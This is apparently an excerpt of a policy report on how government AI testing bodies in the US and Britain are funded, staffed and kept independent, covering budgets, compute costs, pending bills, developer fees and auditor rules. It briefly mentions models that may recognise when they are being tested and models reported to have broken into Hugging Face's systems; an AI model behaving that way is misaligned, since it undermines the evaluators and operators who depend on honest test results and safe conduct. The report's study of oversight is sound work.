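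The administration can find money without waiting for Congress. According to IFP, NIST's leaders have considerable freedom over roughly 70% of the agency's main research account. Other agencies could also pay the centre to run evaluations for them. IFP considers smaller measures such as these payments insufficient even for a limited version of the centre, but an agency could still pay to have one model tested for hacking. The compute would cost $39,000 to $390,000 by the earlier estimate.

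Besides its money problems, the centre has no permanent director. One left in April after a few days, and the next resigned a few months later. In October, Reuters cited a report that three senior officials were to move to the White House. A centre this small would struggle to spend $28 million well until it had replaced them.

### What 40 evaluations can mean

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That count is a poor measure of how much it tested, because the cost of an evaluation varies widely. Running DualChem's 600 questions on Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $240, so 40 such tests would cost less than $10,000, while 40 long hacking tests could cost up to $15.6 million. Outsiders would need the number of tasks, attempts and tokens to tell which of these the centre's work resembles.

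They are now less likely to get them, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings from testing frontier models. Some work with partners still appears, including a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI, and DualChem, which FedScoop described as the first benchmark from the centre's partnership with Scale AI.

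AISI has published much more detail, including token limits, numbers of attempts and average costs for its hacking tests. That is why many of the calculations in the earlier sections use British figures.

### What the bills in Congress would add

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law, with a budget of up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman also supported an increase.

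The bill only authorises spending, which sets how much Congress may provide. Congress has to supply the money through a separate appropriation. The $20 million is also less than the $28 million NIST had already planned for 2027, so without the increase the bill could make it harder to argue for a larger budget.

Neither amount has a stated share for compute, so the table estimates each share using IFP's formula from earlier. The last column shows how many frontier models that share would pay to test once, at the earlier estimate of $75,000 to $426,000 per model for a full suite and a long hacking test.

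| Yearly budget | Origin | Compute | Frontier models tested once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | $0.7 million | 1 to 9 |
| $15 million | 2026 appropriation and loan | $1.0 million | 2 to 13 |
| $20 million | House Science Committee bill | $1.4 million | 3 to 18 |
| $28 million | NIST's plan for 2027 | $1.9 million | 4 to 25 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $6.8 million | 15 to 90 |

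With $28 million, the centre could test 12 frontier models a year if tokens in the hacking test cost no more than about $3.10 per million. At that price, the tests would use its whole compute budget, leaving nothing for retests or for the other 48 models in the earlier illustration. The $100 million version would cover all the testing in the illustration, including retests, at low and moderate token prices, but not at $10 per million.

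IFP's method may also set aside too little for building tests. It assumes that most tests can run for many years before they need major updates. Models beat AISI's Zero Energy network sooner than the institute had expected, which suggests that hacking tests need updating much sooner than that.

The same committee voted 29–0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. University groups that test models could benefit, but they would have to compete with every other kind of AI research. The two bills would fund an American testing centre and a public computing programme, but they would not give the centre its own public machine or reserve part of the programme for testing. The British Roadmap at least connects testing with public computing.

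*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much bigger centre with its own high-security computers. It estimates that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The upper set-up figure approaches the cost of Isambard-AI. The centre's advantage over rented chips would be that developers might trust it with the weights of a closed model, but it would be far too large for release-day tests alone.

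Neither House committee bill had become law by autumn. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House.

### Three stronger proposals

Three newer proposals would go much further than funding a centre. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and finds that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to have advanced models evaluated and to block dangerous ones. The comparison covers the regulators' powers and who would do the testing, but doesn't mention funding or hardware for the tests. The designs still imply quite different compute needs.

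The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Its sponsors, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Evaluators on site could presumably run the model on the company's chips, which would save the government a great deal of money. But unless the law guaranteed them chip time, they could have to wait behind the company's researchers and customers.

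The draft would also allow the government to limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Enforcing this limit would require continuous testing with the same test suite and token budget each time, because a larger budget alone can lengthen a model's time horizon. Otherwise, a change in the test's settings could by itself make a company appear to break or respect the limit.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to do the testing. A slow test would keep a finished product off the market, so the testers would need spare capacity for weeks when several developers apply at once. They would also be under pressure to finish early, which they could easily do by using a smaller token budget.

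Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but has no binding federal safety standards. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November version added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more capable successors. Tests of this ability can be particularly expensive because the model has to train other models, as in MLE-bench.

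Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the forecast rate of 15 frontier models a year, developers would release about 22 more in that time. These proposals will lapse if they are still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### The European Union and other countries

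The European Commission can order a developer to provide API access at a minimum speed, so it could test a closed model largely on the developer's chips. It would still have to pay for staff, graders and simulated networks, and for chips to run open-weight models.

The EU's member states run some of the world's biggest supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European partnership that Britain has also joined. According to the UK government, British researchers and companies can use these machines and the new "AI factories" attached to them. Both serve research and industry in general, so testers would need an agreement like Action 5, preferably one that specifies an amount of compute, to be sure of getting chips when a model comes out.

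Few other governments can make a developer cooperate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer. Among these, only the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated as of 30 July 2026. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and four in five of the institutions involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

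Schwab and colleagues conclude that these states mostly build capacity to observe models. Their study covers laws and institutions, so it can't show how much observing the states can afford. The British Roadmap lists Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the US as having committed billions of dollars to public compute. But as with the European machines, the existence of a large computer is weak evidence that anyone uses it to test models.

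A small country should be able to test open-weight models without owning chips, and it does not need the developer's permission. Renting 16 H100s for 12 separate two-week periods a year costs about $177,000 at October 2026 prices, though the largest models need more chips. Closed models are harder to test because a country with a small market has little to offer a developer in return for early access. It may do better to join with other countries, as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already do to develop shared methods.

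### Britain and the US compared

The table separates what the two bodies have from what officials or legislators have only proposed.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Money in place | £66 million a year, about $88 million | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over 2025 and 2026 |
| Money proposed | Long-term funding commitments, without a published amount on AISI's page | $28 million for 2027 in NIST's plan, $20 million a year in the House bill |
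| Machines in place | Priority access to the AI Research Resource, 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 | Classified testing environments |
| Machines proposed | A dedicated track on a resource 20 times as large by 2030, and a new supercomputer in Edinburgh in 2027 | No separate item in NIST's plan |
| Tests completed | Published hacking results for 11 frontier models released from April 2025 to April 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
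| Publication | Detailed results and open-source tools | Has stopped publishing its research |

Britain is far ahead on funding, which is the easiest part to compare. Hardware is harder to compare because a value in pounds, a speed in exaFLOPS and access to a classified facility can't be converted into one another. The table also has no row for spending on tokens, which both bodies need to test closed models. AISI may have a large budget for tokens, or it may depend on free access from developers, which would make it much less independent.

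The counts of tests have the same weakness. AISI's count of 11 models covers one field over one year, while the American figure covers evaluations of any length since the centre began. Both governments could fill most of these gaps by publishing yearly totals of GPU-hours used, tokens bought or received free, and attempts completed. These totals would show whether a promised share of a supercomputer was used for tests, without revealing the secret questions.

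## Who should pay, and who should control the testing?

Taxpayers fund both the British and the American testing bodies. A government could instead charge developers a fee, make them supply computing power, leave the work to private auditors or rely on donations. The choice affects who can put pressure on the testers, because testers funded by taxes depend on politicians for money rather than on developers.

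### General taxation

Tax money can pay for tests that no company would fund, such as a test of a Chinese open-weight model or of a modified copy with no business behind it. A developer can't cut off that money after a bad result. The cost is also small: the $84 million a year that IFP, an American think tank, proposes for the US centre comes to about 25 cents per American. IFP calculates that the centre would get $850 million if the US gave it the same share of the government budget that Britain gives AISI.

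The main weakness of government funding is that politicians usually set the budget every year, so they can neglect a testing body or shrink it if they dislike its findings.

Developers can afford their own tests. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $84 million on compute and infrastructure in about 18 hours. But developers have little reason to look for results that would delay their products. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders have more reason to look but less money, and according to Hugging Face, academics, journalists and government safety institutes now run out of money before they run into technical limits.

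Public testing partly subsidises the companies' quality control, which is another possible criticism of it. A developer gets free help when public testers find a jailbreak that it then fixes. But the subsidy is small, at most $1.2 million per model even if the whole illustrative budget of $4.3 million to $14.1 million went on 12 frontier models. Public testers can also leave ordinary product testing to the companies. IFP's plan assigns few staff to tests of general ability because industry already does them well. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. This could mean that OpenAI values outside testing or that it wants someone else to pay for it.

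### Fees on developers

With a fee, the companies that create the risk pay for checking it, and the testing body's income can grow with the industry. IFP's $84 million, spread over the 15 frontier models forecast for 2026, would come to $5.6 million per model. A flat fee of that size would be trivial for OpenAI but could stop a university from releasing an open-weight model. A levy on compute spending would be fairer. A 0.1% levy would cost Anthropic alone almost $40 million a year, about four times the American centre's appropriation.

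A regulator funded by fees can come to depend on the companies it regulates. The best-known test of this is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has charged drug makers fees since 1992. In the 2026 financial year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, plus about $442,000 a year for each approved product, with some exceptions. In 2024, industry fees supplied about 46% of the FDA's budget and roughly two-thirds of its money for human drugs.

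Several rules limit the companies' influence. The FDA keeps the fee if it rejects the drug, and the company can't take its application to a rival regulator in the US. The agency may spend the fees only if Congress maintains its own funding for the agency, so that politicians can't use the fees as an excuse to stop paying. However, the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry every five years, when Congress renews the law.

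The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that 3.1% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. The difference is only about one drug in 270, although there had been less time for problems with the newer drugs to appear.

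Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found stronger evidence of harm in a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine. Drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, it suggests that rushing did more damage than any wish to please the companies that paid the fees. But Congress introduced the fees and the deadlines together, so their effects are hard to separate.

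A fee for AI testing could come without a deadline, but companies that pay millions would probably ask for one. A deadline would again tempt testers to cut the token budget.

### Compute that developers must supply

Developers already have the chips and know how to run their own models. A law could require each developer to process 1.9 million tokens a minute for two weeks, enough for the long hacking test in the earlier budget. This would save the government up to $390,000 per model and would probably cost the developer less than that, because the list price of tokens includes the developer's profit.

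Free use of a developer's model threatens the independence of testing when the developer decides how much to give, so the law would have to set the amount and the speed. Even then, the developer would see the test questions. The government would still have to pay for staff and simulated networks, and for testing open-weight models from countries where its law doesn't apply.

Compute from developers does help with another objection, that testing takes chips from science, because tests of closed models run on the developers' chips. Reserving 77 GPUs on Isambard-AI for other tests would hurt the scientists who would have used them, but the government could rent replacements for those scientists for about $1.8 million a year at October 2026 prices and charge developers for the rental.

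### Auditors hired by developers

Brundage and colleagues make a good case for private auditors. Governments may lack the technical skill and speed to do all the checking, and a competitive market could grow faster than a public agency. Auditors can also look at more than the model, including how a company protects its weights and makes safety decisions.

A developer that pays for its own audit can look for a lenient auditor. Suppose four auditors each have an independent 20% chance of writing a lenient report. If the developer can get a private first opinion from all four before hiring one, it has a 59% chance of finding at least one lenient auditor.

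Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to prevent this kind of shopping. They also want disclosure of all financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would resemble the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. Companies would pay fees into a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign one to each audit. In the example above, the chance of a lenient report would fall back to 20%.

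But the fee would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. Governments could make that costly by buying AI only from companies that submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues already recommend including audit requirements in public procurement.

The White House has chosen a much looser version, a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. According to Stan, the accord had no dates until the White House published them in a statement on X on 3 December.

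The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, they are to form an internal safety team and announce how they will implement technical controls, including some to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by then.

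This leaves 28 days to hire an auditor. An auditor who starts on 31 December has one month before the board committee is supposed to meet. That is enough time for a long hacking test if the developer supplies the tokens quickly, but hardly enough to examine a whole company. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement the clearinghouse proposal is meant to replace.

### Philanthropy or a foundation

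Donors can pay for unusual work without waiting for a budget vote. IFP backs the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which charities and companies could support NIST, the American centre's parent agency. The foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships that a government agency can't easily run. If Congress does not pass the bill before 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it for a third time.

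Donors can stop giving whenever they like, so a foundation is a poor way to pay for tests that have to run at every release. IFP says the centre's core work would still need money from Congress. Donations from AI companies would also create a conflict of interest. A charity might do more good by paying to repeat a random sample of other people's tests, which costs little and could expose careless or lenient auditors.

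A more serious objection to public spending on compute is that skilled staff and good tests are scarcer than chips. Foundation money for fellowships would address this. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) says that most people who can run expert evaluations at scale work for AI companies. IFP warns that hiring senior researchers will require salaries above the normal government pay limit.

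The objection is right that most of the money should go to staff, and IFP's plan already spends most of its budget that way. Cutting the $5.7 million for compute would pay for about 16 more experts, but they would have little compute for their tests when a new model came out.

Governments could also look for testers outside the AI companies. Kennedy and colleagues describe an exercise run with NIST in autumn 2024, in which any adult living in the US could try to make three AI systems misbehave. It had 457 participants, and the organisers picked testers for a second exercise from the 30 with the highest scores. The tasks were mild, such as getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice, so the exercise is weak evidence that a government could find experts in weapons or hacking this way.

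### What happened at the American centre

The US centre, now called CAISSI, shows that public money does not guarantee independence. In April 2026, the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had given up valuable stock in Anthropic to take the job. According to The Next Web, he was reportedly removed because of his connection to a company the administration was fighting.

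The Trump administration then told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre still lacked a permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

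The account of the new reporting line comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics quoted in the story see a loss of independence and fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The centre has no permanent director, so it is badly placed to resist. It also publishes nothing, so outsiders can't compare its findings with what officials say about them.

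Others think working more closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since a $10 million division of the Commerce Department may struggle to get attention, and a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can call the developer's chief executive that day.

Both readings could be right, since the centre could gain influence over the president while losing its independence. So far there is more public evidence that it has lost independence. The reports stopped, and the centre's allocation was still $10 million in November. But the reports stopped months before the Associated Press described the new reporting line, so that arrangement probably did not cause the halt. A larger budget request for 2028 or a published finding that embarrassed a large American developer would support the more hopeful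 reading.

National security can justify some of the secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help attackers, but it doesn't justify withholding every score. AISI also belongs to a government department, and it publishes detailed results. The US federal agency that crash-tests cars also shares its data with the public.

The secrecy also extends to the White House's voluntary testing framework. In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents about the framework, but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked developers to keep new models from British testers.

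One response is to move the testing outside the agencies. The US government already sponsors research centres that private organisations run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes such a centre for the Commerce Department. In a separate memo for the federation, Mingyan Liu suggests that existing centres check the NSA's classified assessments of hacking ability. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they depend for money on the agency that sponsors them rather than on AI developers. In Liu's plan, government agencies would still make the final decision.

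### Rules that could protect the testers

Since every source of money brings some pressure, the rules for spending it may matter more than the source.

| Rule | What it helps prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed money for several years | Budget cuts after an unwelcome result | Testing costs can outgrow the budget |
| Published criteria for choosing models | Testing a government's opponents and sparing its friends | Developers can keep a model just outside the criteria |
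| Duty to publish | Hidden or delayed results | Officials can stretch the exceptions |
| Reserved time for outside researchers | Unnoticed errors in official tests | Outsiders still need access to closed models |

A five-year budget, like the five-year terms of the drug-fee law, would protect testers from an annual fight over money. But if the cost of testing a model doubled every year, the same sum would buy a sixteenth as many tests in the fifth year as in the first. A better law would guarantee a certain amount of testing, such as ten attempts at every task for each frontier model, and adjust the funding each year.

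Selection criteria matter because a government may favour some developers over others. If Burns lost his job over his link to Anthropic, the same hostility could affect which models the centre tests. A published rule could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, every open-weight model that does well on a cheap screening test, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would make it harder for developers to avoid testing by staying just below a threshold. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models.

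Requiring a testing centre to publish all its results probably does the most to protect its independence, because withholding some results can mislead the public even if every published result is true. Suppose a centre tests 12 models, finds four alarming and withholds three of those four reports. The public then sees one alarming result in nine instead of one in three.

The law could require the centre to publish, within 60 days, the model's version, its score, the token budget, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. The centre could withhold test questions, working attacks and steps towards making a weapon. Someone other than the White House or the developer, such as a legislative committee with access to the full reports, should rule on these exceptions, and the centre should publish the number of reports it withholds.

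The strongest argument against such a duty is that a published score may falsely reassure people, for instance if the model recognised the test or was given too few tokens. But developers publish their own scores, so if the public testers publish nothing, people see only the companies' figures. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when one no longer holds. A new scaffold or an update to the model would cancel the old result until somebody repeated the test.

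They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an auditor was able to check. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth aren't feasible yet. Testers writing a report today should therefore state that the developer could have misled them.

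Outside researchers could check the official results if they had some of the compute. A tenth of the 77 reserved chips would give them about 67,000 GPU-hours a year, worth about $185,000 at October 2026 prices. That is enough to host a trillion-parameter open-weight model about 12 times, for two weeks each time. For closed models, the government would have to negotiate for the researchers to get a share of its API access. The government should not choose the researchers itself, because it could pass over its critics. A lottery among qualified applicants would avoid this.
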